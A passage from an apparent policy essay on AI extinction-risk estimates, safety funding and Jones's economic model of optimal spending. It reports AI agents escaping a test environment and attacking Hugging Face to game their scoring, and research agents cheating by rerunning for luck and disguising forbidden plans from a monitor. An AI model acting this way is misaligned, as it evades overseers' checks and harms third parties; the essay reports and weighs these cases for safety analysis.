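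Others give higher estimates, but with conditions or without a date. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, at about 50 percent with no stated time horizon. It also lists Marcus Williams of OpenAI at a reported 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

Those who give high estimates argue that people are handing more and more decisions to AI systems whose goals they cannot reliably set. David Krueger, who heads the nonprofit Evitable, told the Los Angeles Times that these decisions already include whom to kill in war. If such a system became much more capable than people and its goals conflicted with theirs, people might not be able to stop it. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers the death of everyone the most likely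 outcome. He suggests that a self-improving AI could create new organisms in an automated laboratory.

Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* includes objections to the scenario of an AI-designed plague from Eric Xing, who holds doctorates in microbiology and computer science. Xing stresses that turning a design into a working pathogen takes a lot of physical work. He says the sequence, temperature, order and surroundings all have to be right or the whole thing fails, and that if this were simple, drug design would be easy too. This is a strong reason to doubt that an AI model could quickly bring about a deadly plague. It applies less to a slow loss of control in which people build and run the laboratories themselves.

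Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects to the predictions because nobody can prove or disprove them. Her objection weakens any precise figure, including a confident estimate near zero. Some members of the 2026 panel give low numbers because they expect smaller disasters to push governments into protective rules before anything kills a tenth of humanity.

Lack of knowledge may explain some of the disagreement. *Why do Experts Disagree* reports that many AI experts have had little exposure to basic ideas in AI safety. But the AI Impacts survey respondents who had thought least about the subject had the same median estimate as everyone else, so explaining the ideas to more researchers might not bring their estimates closer together.

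The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, reviews research but does not represent the views of every contributor or government. According to the report, AI systems at the time could not yet permanently escape human control, but they were improving at relevant skills such as working independently. The report treats the likelihood of such an escape as disputed.

### What the Hugging Face attack adds

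In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, investigated at OpenAI's invitation. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports their findings that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored and get around it.

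The attack supports one step in the argument for a high risk, because it shows that agents can go beyond the limits set for them and work together in large numbers. It is much weaker evidence for the later steps. The agents were seeking information about a test, and nothing in the account suggests that they tried to harm people or could have resisted shutdown for long.

A single attack does not yield a probability of catastrophe, because no one has a way to measure how likely such an attack is in a world headed for catastrophe relative to a safe one. Suppose someone starts at 5 percent and thinks the attack is twice as likely in a world headed for catastrophe. The odds of catastrophe double from 1:19 to 2:19, which raises the probability to 2/21, or about 9.5 percent. If the attack is equally likely in both worlds, the estimate stays at 5 percent.

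All the surveys above predate the attack. The publication Cybernews ran a smaller one afterwards, questioning 103 AI researchers in early October. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30 percent found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33 percent found it somewhat plausible. Cybernews did not ask how likely a catastrophe was, so the answers cannot show whether estimates have risen.

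### From a century to ten years

Budgets cover years rather than centuries, so comparing the risk with spending requires converting it to a shorter period. The usual method assumes a constant hazard, meaning that the risk is the same each year if humanity has survived until then. If the probability over *T* years is *p*, the ten-year risk is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(10/*T*).

Take the median of 5 percent within 100 years:

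1. The chance of getting through the century is 1 − 0.05 = 0.95.
2. A century has ten decades. If each has the same chance *s* of passing safely, then *s*^10 = 0.95.
3. The tenth root of 0.95 is about 0.9949, which is the chance of getting through one decade.
4. The ten-year risk is 1 − 0.9949 = 0.0051, or about 0.5 percent.

The hazard may well change over time. It could be low now and rise as AI becomes more capable. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2042. If the danger starts only then, most of it is more than ten years away. The hazard could also peak during a transition period and fall once people learn to control the technology.

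The 2026 panel gave forecasts for three dates, so a separate hazard can be calculated for each period. In the figures below, each forecast runs to the end of the stated year.

| Period | Yearly risk, slow progress | Yearly risk, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 to 2030 | 0.02% | 0.22% |
| 2031 to 2050 | 0.05% | 0.21% |
| 2051 to 2100 | 0.02% | 0.11% |

With rapid progress, the yearly risk is about twice as high before 2050 as afterwards. This gives a risk of 2.1 percent for the ten years from mid-2026, compared with 1.4 percent if the yearly risk were constant until 2100. With slow progress, the corresponding figures are 0.33 and 0.27 percent. For this panel, the choice of scenario affects the ten-year risk far more than how the yearly risk changes over time.

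The table below uses the 2026 panel's dated forecasts and assumes a constant hazard rate for the other long-range estimates. The 2024 survey's main question had no time limit, so its row assumes that the whole 10 percent risk falls within a century. The superforecasters' figure covers extinction from every cause, so it is an upper limit for extinction from AI. Anyone who needs only three values for a cost calculation could use 0.1, 1 and 10 percent, but should state which event they refer to, because the rows describe different events.

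| Whose estimate | Event | As stated | Ten-year risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Existential catastrophe from AI | Effectively zero | About 0% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from any cause | 1% by 2100 | 0.13% |
| Expert panel, 2026, slow progress | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2% by 2100 | 0.33% |
| Experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI | About 3% by 2100 | 0.4% |
| AI researchers, 2023, median | Extinction or disempowerment | 5% in 100 years | 0.5% |
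| AI researchers, 2024, median | Extinction or disempowerment | 10%, no time limit | 1.0% |
| AI researchers, 2023, mean | Extinction or disempowerment | 14.4% in 100 years | 1.5% |
| Expert panel, 2026, rapid progress | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 10% by 2100 | 2.1% |
| Hubinger | Extinction from AI | Over 10% within a decade | Over 10% |

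## Whether more money would buy more safety

The right budget for AI safety research depends on how much each additional dollar reduces the risk, and nobody has measured that. Researchers cannot compare two worlds with different research budgets the way they compare vaccinated and unvaccinated people to test a vaccine. They can only check the steps between spending and lower risk: whether the money reaches capable people, whether those people find and fix real faults in AI systems, and whether companies and governments act on the results.

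### How much money the field could absorb

AI safety is a small field. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a count posted on an online forum, estimates that the equivalent of about 600 full-time staff worked on technical safety research in 2025, and another 500 on policy, advocacy and similar work. The same author had counted 300 technical and 100 other staff in 2022. The number of technical staff has grown by about 21 percent a year since 2010.

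These figures are rough. The author guessed each organisation's staff from its website, LinkedIn and publications, and probably counted too few people at the AI companies. The author counted 30 at Google DeepMind, for example, while one reader put its safety team at more than 40. Another reader noticed that the author's revisions had all been upward and suggested that the true total might be 50 to 100 percent higher. Even 1,200 people would be few for a problem of this size. Olson (2026) reckons in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the companies' safety staff might fit on one transatlantic flight.

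*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, reports that experienced safety researchers were paid 150 dollars an hour. At that rate, a researcher would cost roughly 300,000 dollars for a working year of 2,000 hours. Six hundred researchers would cost 180 million dollars a year, not counting computing power. An extra 100 million a year would pay for about 330 more, if a funder could find them.

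The best evidence that more money could buy more safety comes from Britain's Alignment Project, a grant programme that UK AISI runs with other governments, companies and charities. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals and funded 60 of them. The programme had £27 million, or about £450,000 per project.

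Most of the rejected applications are weak evidence about whether money was short, because nobody outside UK AISI knows how many were any good. The 41 proposals that reached the final stage but got nothing are better evidence. Funding them all at the average grant size would have cost about 18 million pounds. Some probably failed on quality, since expert reviewers assessed each one, so funding only the good ones would have cost less. But a larger, reliable fund would attract people who did not apply to this one.

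A smaller British scheme was just as selective. UK AISI's *Strengthening AI Resilience* reports more than 300 applications for 20 grants of up to £200,000 each, for work on protecting infrastructure and public services from AI-related failures.

Researchers also need to know that funding will continue. A professor who might hire three doctoral students for four years can't rely on a single funding round to do so. UK AISI had planned to open another round of the Alignment Project in the summer of 2026. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* described a similar programme that year as unlikely, although the institute expected to offer other academic grants.

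### What public money has produced so far

UK AISI's clearest results come from testing models before their release. OpenAI and Anthropic published documents on the abilities and risks of GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable when they released those models. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the documents list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI.

A company that learns of a weakness before release can fix it, watch for attempts to exploit it, or restrict who may use the model. That benefit came from an institute that costs less than 100 million dollars a year. But a list of weaknesses does not show how many attacks the tests prevented, or how many of them the company's own staff would have found a month later.

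Tests also miss faults. After reviewing cybersecurity incidents that involved its own models, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release auditing had not warned it of misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for that behaviour, including a hacking exercise with a deliberate flaw and no permitted solution. More spending on tests therefore protects mainly against the faults that testers think to look for, and they think of some only after an accident.

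The Alignment Project's grants are too recent to have produced much, but they have changed who works on the problem. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the theory of incentives to the control of AI systems. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are trying to make the outcome of AI training easier to predict. No one knows yet whether any of this will make a deployed system safer.

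### When AI agents do the research

If good researchers are scarce, AI systems might do some of their work. Chen and colleagues tested this in August 2026, in a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They chose ten kinds of misbehaviour that existing tests can measure, including deception, agreeing with whatever the user believes, and complying with disguised harmful requests.

For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. Once a monitoring program approved the code, the agent trained a small model for about half an hour on a single chip. A separate program scored the outcome, and the agents shared their scores and tried again.

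The best methods reduced all ten kinds of misbehaviour. They also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 human researchers took up to eight hours to develop ideas for seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one, while human ideas closed 20 percent, according to Anthropic.

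That contest was uneven. The agents could try about 150 methods for each problem and keep the best, while the human researchers could not revise an idea after seeing how it did. Keeping the best of so many attempts also inflates the winning score, because luck affects every measurement. Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison, and say that researchers at the leading companies might have done better. Anthropic also sells the model that did the work.

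An agent cost about $4 an hour, and a human researcher cost $150. Five agents working for 48 hours would therefore cost about $960, compared with $36,000 for five people working the same hours.

The agents needed supervision too. A monitor caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods they tried. In 26 of these, an agent had rerun the same model hoping for a luckier score, and in eight it had tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the program that reviewed its proposals. None of the study's best reported methods came from these attempts, but an agent that tried harder to avoid detection might succeed.

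Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which agents worked on how to supervise a strong model using only a weaker one. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, the agents outperformed human researchers on this problem too. It is closer to the long-run danger, because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

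### Would computing power become the scarce input?

When research labour is cheap, other costs matter more. Computing power was also cheap in the August study. Each trial used one chip for half an hour, so 150 trials cost 225 dollars at an assumed 3 dollars per chip-hour.

But Chen and colleagues expect that harder failures may appear only when an agent works for days, and that observing them reliably may take many long runs. If each of the 150 trials needed 100 chips for three days, the trials would use 1.08 million chip-hours in total and cost about 3.2 million dollars. The agents' time would be a trivial part of that cost even if it were ten times as expensive as before. For such work, computing power would be the main limit, and a government could ease it with money alone.

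Other problems have no good test. An agent that searches for a fix needs a score to judge whether its last attempt was better, and nobody knows how to score a model's honesty on questions that people cannot answer. Chen and colleagues also checked each test by hand before using it, reading about 25 examples and 25 model responses. Cheap agents would therefore increase the demand for people who can invent good measurements, and more chips would help little until those people had done so.

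### Pay and the supply of experts

Governments struggle to match industry pay. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, hopes to bring experts into CAISI for "tours of duty", meaning limited periods of government service, FedScoop reported. A larger appropriation alone would not raise salaries much, because federal law limits what most civil servants can earn.

Britain has shown that a government can overcome some of these hiring problems. UK AISI says it has recruited more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and credits a structure that lets it operate like a startup. It also offers them large computing resources and early access to the best models. Some people will also accept lower pay for work they think matters. CAISI is small but employs some of Washington's strongest technical experts, according to Transformer. One is Paul Christiano,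 who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI.

A more serious problem is that hiring may only move researchers between employers. If CAISI recruits 50 university safety researchers, the government gains their expertise but the field doesn't grow. The total amount of safety research increases only when new people enter the field or researchers become more productive. Training newcomers takes years and uses the time of senior researchers, who are scarce. Grants can bring in economists and mathematicians more quickly, as the Alignment Project has done, though they also have to learn the subject.

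### Safety work that speeds up capability

Another objection is that public money might make the danger arrive sooner. A model that follows instructions more reliably is safer, but it is also a better product, which brings in money for building more capable models.

In 2024 Richard Ren and colleagues gave the name "safetywashing" to the practice of presenting general progress as progress on safety. They found that scores on many safety tests rose with a model's general ability. A developer could therefore appear to be making its models safer when it was only making them more capable.

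Later research has separated safety from general ability more carefully. Chen and colleagues used a deception test that Ren had since helped to build. It checks whether a model under pressure asserts something it knows to be false, and knowing more facts does not raise the score. Chen and colleagues also compared each model with its own earlier version and rejected any method that clearly damaged its general abilities. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, though the samples were too small to rule out chance. The safety gains did not come from a general rise in ability, and if anything may have come with a slight loss of it.

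This addresses the complaint about measurement better than the worry about speed. Agents that can search for safer training methods can also search for more powerful ones, and a developer gets quick feedback on whether a model has become better at programming. Chen and colleagues themselves warn that, for this reason, alignment may improve more slowly than capability. A government can reduce the problem by funding tests for dangerous behaviour and ways to monitor running systems, which do less to make a model more powerful than general tools for automating research do.

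### Private money and a broken promise

Public money would add little if companies and charities already paid for everything worth doing. Their spending is hard to add up because companies' safety work is mixed with other research. The 2025 count lists 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. At 300,000 dollars each, those 85 people would cost about 26 million dollars a year. The three companies probably spend much more, because the count likely misses some staff, salaries are higher than that, and chips add to the cost.

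Philanthropic funding for technical work has also been modest. Open Philanthropy, the field's largest charitable funder, now called Coefficient Giving, gave about 12 million dollars to technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder. The Alignment Project began in 2025 with a little over 15 million pounds, more than Open Philanthropy gave to such projects in all of 2024.

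The best-known private commitment is OpenAI's 2023 promise to give 20 percent of its computing power, over four years, to a new team working on the control of superhuman AI. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to about half a dozen people familiar with the team, who all said it never received anything close to that share. Managers repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. One person said nobody had settled whether the promise meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent every year, or very little until the fourth year.

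The team had published work on using a weak model to control a stronger one, but the shortage of chips held back its more ambitious ideas. In May 2024 its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company, and OpenAI broke up the remaining team of about 25. Kahn's sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not respond to him, but Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

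The broken promise shows that a company can redirect its safety resources when products need the same chips, and that outsiders have little power to stop it. A university grant does not depend on a company's product schedule. Still, one broken promise does not show that companies neglect safety in general. OpenAI later gave 5.6 million pounds to the Alignment Project, and its leaders said in 2024 that they wanted to put more effort into testing models under development.

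Public grants could also lead companies to spend less on safety research. If the government adds 100 million dollars and companies cut 40 million from similar work, the field gains 60 million. The risk is highest for work companies need anyway, such as stopping customer-service chatbots from giving bad advice, and lower for studies a company would rather not see published.

### Money and influence at CAISI

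A $10 million loan from the government's Technology Modernization Fund, split over two years, supplemented CAISI's appropriation and raised its 2026 funds to about $15 million, according to Transformer. Yet CAISI lost two directors that year, and its test reports stopped appearing.

In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days as director of CAISI. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. In May the Commerce Department took down web pages about CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. Members of Congress began to ask why in August.

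The centre's findings also had little effect on decisions. CAISI seems to have tested the technology only days before the administration imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable. Transformer describes the decision as the outcome of a struggle among presidential advisers, business leaders and cabinet members, in which the tests had little influence. No law requires companies or agencies to act on CAISI's results. UK AISI has no regulatory powers either, but it advises regulators and works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

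CAISI has since moved closer to the president. In October the administration planned to transfer three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. They would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Two former officials said CAISI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

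Critics fear that the White House could soften or bury findings that the technology industry dislikes. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) also gives the opposite view, that being closer to Trump could make the centre more prominent and perhaps bring it more money. The British institute offers some support for this view. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and that access has probably helped the institute's work reach decision-makers.

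But access that depends on individuals can end when they leave. In November the administration replaced Cairncross, as Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* reported. H.R. 9363 would give CAISI a firmer basis by writing its duties into law. Publishing results matters at least as much. If CAISI tests a model and keeps the result secret, the company may still fix the fault, but other developers cannot learn from it and nobody outside can check the work. Under those conditions, a larger budget would not bring a proportional increase in the centre's value.

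### What the next dollar would buy

The table shows how many researchers three yearly budgets would pay for at $300,000 per researcher, if none of the money were spent on computing power. The last column shows how long the field would take to grow from 600 people to that size if it kept growing at 21 percent a year.

| Yearly budget | Researchers | Share of the 2025 field | Years of growth needed |
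|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 170 | 28% | None |
| $1 billion | 3,300 | 560% | 9 |
| $310 billion | 1 million | 170,000% | 39 |

The case for spending more is good at the scale of tens of millions of dollars a year. Funding the 41 British finalists that received no money would cost roughly 25 million dollars, and a testing centre with CAISI's budget could use several times as many staff. These projects and jobs already exist or could within a year or two. The benefit would still depend on who chose the projects and whether anyone could read the results.

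A government spending billions a year on safety research would run short of people first. It could not hire 3,300 good safety researchers next year, because there are not that many. It could build up to that number over a decade and meanwhile spend much of the money on computing power. A billion dollars would pay for about 300 of the expensive searches imagined above, at $3.2 million each. The three-hundredth might find nothing useful if researchers had not invented enough good tests by then. Because the last few hundred million dollars might achieve little, a gradual increase with regular checks makes more sense than a single jump.

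The record of safety research does not show what spending hundreds of billions a year would achieve. The field could not plausibly employ enough people to use that much, so nearly all of it would have to go to chips, data centres and protecting other systems, such as power grids and hospitals. AI agents might one day turn computing power into safety research on that scale, but the August study spent only about a thousand dollars on agents for each problem, and covered only problems it could already measure. Jones's support for spending at this level therefore rests on an assumed relation between money and risk that nobody has observed.

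## Economic models of the best level of spending

Economists who calculate the right budget have to assume how much spending lowers the risk from AI, because nobody has measured it. In the best-known attempt, Jones asks how much income a society should give up to reduce the chance that AI kills everyone. In a newer model, Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks who should give up the computing power that safety research needs.

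### The choice in Jones's model

The model follows one typical person through a first period of *T* years. The person has an income *y* and divides it between consumption, *c*, and spending to reduce the risk, *x*. At the end of the period, either AI kills everyone or the danger is over. If the danger is over, the person lives out a normal life and spends nothing more on the risk.

The person chooses *x* to make this sum as large as possible:

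*u*(*c*) + (1 − δ(*x*)) × β*V*

Here *u*(*c*) is the satisfaction, or utility, from consumption, and δ(*x*) is the probability of extinction when spending is *x*. *V* is the value of the remaining life, and β discounts that value because it comes later.

One more dollar of mitigation costs the satisfaction that the dollar would have bought, *u*′(*c*). It also lowers the probability of extinction by −δ′(*x*), and so improves the chance of enjoying β*V*. At the best level of spending, cost and gain are equal:

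*u*′(*c*) = −δ′(*x*) × β*V*

Economists call this the first-order condition. Jones rearranges it into a product of three factors:

*s*/(1 − *s*) = η × δ × *v*

- *s* is the share of income that goes to mitigation, so the left side is mitigation divided by consumption.
- η is the effectiveness of spending: the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent.
- δ is the risk itself.
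- *v*, short for β*V*/(*u*′(*c*)*c*), is the value of the person's remaining life as a multiple of consumption.

For a quick estimate, Jones sets effectiveness at 0.01 and the risk at 1 percent. He values a life at 10 million dollars, which is about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. The best level of spending is then 0.01 × 1% × 180, or about 1.8 percent of GDP.

The 0.01 has no data behind it. Jones calls it plausible, and an effectiveness of 0.001 would be hard to rule out and would give 0.18 percent. Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York put two question marks over the number in his slides, *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*

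"Mitigation" in this model also covers much more than research. In slides from August 2025, Jones suggests slowing AI down and concentrating on narrow systems, such as those for medical research, as well as paying for safety work. If a slowdown costs the economy 200 billion dollars in lost output, that counts as spending just as a grant would. Only part of one percent of GDP in Jones's sense would therefore fund research or pass through an agency like CAISI.

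### From a 1 percent risk to 15.8 percent of GDP

The quick estimate treats effectiveness as fixed, although it should change as spending grows. For the full model, Jones assumes that risk falls along this curve:

δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀*e*^(−α*Nx*)

The risk without any mitigation is δ₀, and φ is the share of it that money can remove. Each of *N* people spends *x*, and α sets how quickly the removable part shrinks. Each further dollar removes the same fraction of the remaining removable risk.

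To choose α, Jones asks what share of the removable risk would disappear if the country spent an entire year's GDP on reducing it. He calls that share ξ, which gives α*N* = −*T* × ln(1 − ξ).

Jones's baseline assumes a 1 percent risk over ten years, half of which can be removed. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, lowering the total risk to 0.75 percent. The typical person is 40 and has about 40 years left, but only 30 when the danger arrives, so Jones lowers the value of life from 10 million to 7.5 million dollars and then discounts it by 1 percent a year. He also assumes that giving up income hurts more as people have less of it, so that another dollar matters four times as much when consumption halves.

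With these values, the best spending is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years. At today's GDP of about 31 trillion dollars, that is 4.9 trillion a year. Jones then changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Best yearly spending, share of GDP | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
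| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of it | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| Life valued at $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| Danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% | 0.56% |

More effective spending doesn't always justify a larger budget. If spending equal to a year's GDP removed 80 percent of the removable risk, the country would spend less than at baseline, because it would finish the useful work sooner.

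Jones also ran the model ten million times with values drawn at random. The risk ranged from 0 to 2 percent, the removable share from 0 to 100 percent, the value of life from 5 to 15 million dollars, and the wait from 5 to 20 years. The share that spending a year's GDP would remove ranged from 0 to 99 percent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP across the runs. It was at least 1 percent in 65.1 percent of runs and zero in 33.1 percent. When Jones let the risk range up to 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent of GDP, and the share of runs in which the best level was zero fell to 12.8 percent.

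These percentages depend on the ranges he chose and are not the probability that a large budget is right. He drew the risk uniformly from between 0 and 2 percent, so only one run in twenty had a risk below 0.1 percent. Someone who thought a risk between 0.01 and 0.1 percent was as likely as one between 0.1 and 1 percent would draw many more low values and get many more zeros.

### When the best spending is zero

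Spending nothing is best when even the first dollar brings back less than a dollar's worth of safety. In the model's terms, with *u*′(*y*) for the value of a dollar when nobody has yet given anything up, that happens when

α*N* × φδ₀ × β*V*/*u*′(*y*) < 1

The baseline values show how small the risk would have to be:

1. The value of remaining life is 180 × 30/40 × 0.99^10, or about 122 times yearly consumption.
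2. Effectiveness, α*N*, is −10 × ln(0.5), or 6.93.
3. Half the risk is removable, so the left side is 6.93 × 0.5 × 122 × δ₀, or about 423 × δ₀.
4. It equals 1 when δ₀ is 1/423, or 0.24 percent over ten years.

Jones also gives a shortcut that replaces 6.93 with 5 and 122 with 120. That puts the break-even risk at 1/300, or 0.33 percent. This figure is too high because the shortcut understates how much the first dollars achieve.

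The difference between the shortcut and the exact formula matters for the lower forecasts. The superforecasters of 2022 put the ten-year risk of extinction from any cause at about 0.13 percent, which is too low to justify any spending under either calculation. The expert panel of 2026 gave about 0.33 percent if AI progress is slow. That is right at the shortcut's threshold, but under the exact formula it justifies spending 3.7 percent of GDP a year. However, the panel was estimating the chance that more than a tenth of humanity would die, while Jones's formula assumes that everyone dies. If a disaster killed just over a tenth, each person's risk of dying in it would be a little above 0.03 percent, far below either threshold.

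Above the threshold, the best budget rises steeply. It goes from zero to 1 percent of GDP as the risk goes from 0.24 to 0.26 percent, a difference in risk too small for forecasters to detect.

### Ten years of costs against one year's consumption

A more serious problem is the total cost over the decade. By Jones's calculation, removing all of the removable risk at baseline is worth about 60 percent of one year's GDP. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years would cost 158 percent of one year's GDP, more than twice that amount, and would remove only two-thirds of the removable risk.

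The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. Jones sets α by counting one year's GDP as a tenth of the income in a ten-year period, but he values life at 180 times a single year's consumption, which is 18 times the consumption of a ten-year period. Elsewhere in the paper he spreads the benefit over time, dividing a willingness to pay of more than a year's GDP over two decades to get 5 percent a year, but he leaves that step out of the formal model.

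A comparison in dollars also shows that spending a full year's GDP would not be worthwhile. It would cost about 85,000 dollars per person. In the baseline, it would lower the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth 25,000 dollars per person if a life is valued at 10 million dollars.

With both sides in the same units, the break-even risk is ten times higher, about 2.4 percent over ten years, and the best level of spending at baseline is zero. Most of the ten million simulations would probably return zero too. The baseline result is still zero even if the country pays only once, out of a single year's GDP.

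The table shows the formula's results for several of the forecasts, with Jones's other baseline values unchanged and each forecast treated as a risk of extinction.

| Ten-year risk | Forecast near that level | Best yearly spending, Jones's formula | With matching units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13% | Superforecasters, 2022 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.33% | Expert panel, 2026, slow progress | 3.7% | 0 |
| 0.5% | AI researchers, 2023, median | 8.3% | 0 |
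| 1% | AI researchers, 2024, median | 15.8% | 0 |
| 2.1% | Expert panel, 2026, rapid progress | 23.7% | 0 |
| 10% | Hubinger (his figure is "more than" this) | 39.5% | 15.8% |

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a result from computer security that Gordon and Loeb published in 2002. Under broad assumptions, the best level of spending on protection never exceeds about 37 percent (1/*e*) of the expected loss, and is often far less.

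On a curve like Jones's, if the first dollar returns *a* dollars, the best total budget is ln(*a*)/*a* of the removable loss, which is never more than 1/*e*, or about 37 percent. The removable loss at baseline is about 60 percent of a year's GDP, so however effective the spending is, the best total budget can't exceed 22 percent of a year's GDP, or 2.2 percent a year for ten years. To justify 1 percent a year, spending a year's GDP would have to remove about 87 percent of the removable risk instead of half.

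This means that Jones's baseline cannot support the conclusion he draws from it, and that the best level of spending depends even more on how effective the first dollars are. It does not show that governments should spend nothing.

### One curve for every budget

Jones's curve is least informative about those first dollars. He sets its slope by imagining the effect of spending a whole year's GDP, about 31 trillion dollars, and uses the curve to infer the effect of smaller sums. After ten years of spending 1 percent of GDP, or roughly 3 trillion dollars in total, the next dollar still removes 93 percent as much risk as the first, so the curve implies that good research projects hardly run out.

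That also explains why the best level of spending is above zero but below 1 percent of GDP in only 1.8 percent of the simulation runs. Every AI safety budget that a government has so far adopted or seriously considered falls in that range.

Suppose instead that research could remove only a twentieth of a 1 percent risk, and that the first 10 billion dollars removed half of that twentieth, the next 10 billion half of what remained, and so on. These figures are invented. At 10 million dollars a life, removing the full twentieth would be worth 1.7 trillion dollars to 340 million Americans. The first dollar would return about 118 dollars, but the best budget would be only 69 billion dollars over the decade, or about 0.02 percent of GDP a year, because further spending would return less than it cost. A government facing such diminishing returns could be spending far too little today and still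 have no reason to spend close to 1 percent of GDP.

The evidence on how many researchers the field can absorb fits a curve of this kind better than it fits Jones's, at least for research. The curve may be flatter for mitigation as a whole, since a country can always protect more hospitals and power stations.

Jones's curve also assumes that every dollar lowers the risk, which rules out spending that does harm. In *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a forum discussion of his paper (the title means by a factor of more than a thousand), one commenter pointed out that people who work on AI risk often accuse each other of making it worse. The commenter feared that spending 100 billion dollars a year could leave the world in more danger than spending nothing.

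Jones has suggested a smaller budget in his talks. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) calls it easy to justify spending a third of 1 percent of GDP, or 100 billion dollars a year. Over ten years that is a trillion dollars. At 10 million dollars a life, and without discounting, this spending would break even if it cut the risk to Americans by 0.03 percentage points, for example from 1 percent to 0.97 percent. On the baseline curve, a trillion dollars cuts the risk by only about 0.011 points, so the first trillion would need to be more than two and a half times as effective as Jones assumes. Mitigation may be that effective, but the value of life cannot show whether it is.

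Jones told Gilson that he could not say exactly what the right level of spending is, only that it is far above the current level. That weaker claim still holds after the change of units if early research is effective.

### The Covid-19 comparison

Jones supports his large numbers by pointing to the pandemic, when the United States lost nearly 4 percent of GDP as people cut back on economic activity in response to a disease that killed about 0.3 percent of the population. He argues that similar spending could be worthwhile if many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large.

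Taken at face value, the comparison supports much less than 15.8 percent. Suppose the 4 percent was the cost of a single year. A 1 percent risk is a little over three times as large, so it would justify spending about 13 percent of one year's GDP, or 1.3 percent a year over a decade.

The pandemic is a poor guide to the right amount. Jones says that it was short and that there is little sense that 4 percent was the best response. In an earlier paper, he, Robert Hall and Peter Klenow found that Americans should have been willing to give up 28 percent of GDP to avoid a death rate of 0.44 percent. That figure, too, measures the value of avoiding the deaths, which is more than it makes sense to spend on measures that only partly work.

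The 0.3 percent is also the share of people who died despite the precautions. To judge whether the sacrifice was worth it, we need to know how many deaths it prevented. And much of the 4 percent came from people staying home because they were afraid of getting ill, rather than from a decision by Congress. Staying home mainly reduced their own risk.

### What other economists have objected to

Judith Chevalier, the discussant of Jones's paper at the National Bureau of Economic Research, agrees that society should invest significantly more to reduce AI risk. But in *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) doubts that the value of a statistical life shows how much people would pay to prevent extinction. Jones has to assume that the loss of humanity equals the sum of the losses of each person. Some people would put it higher because there would be no future generations, while governments behave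 as if it were lower.

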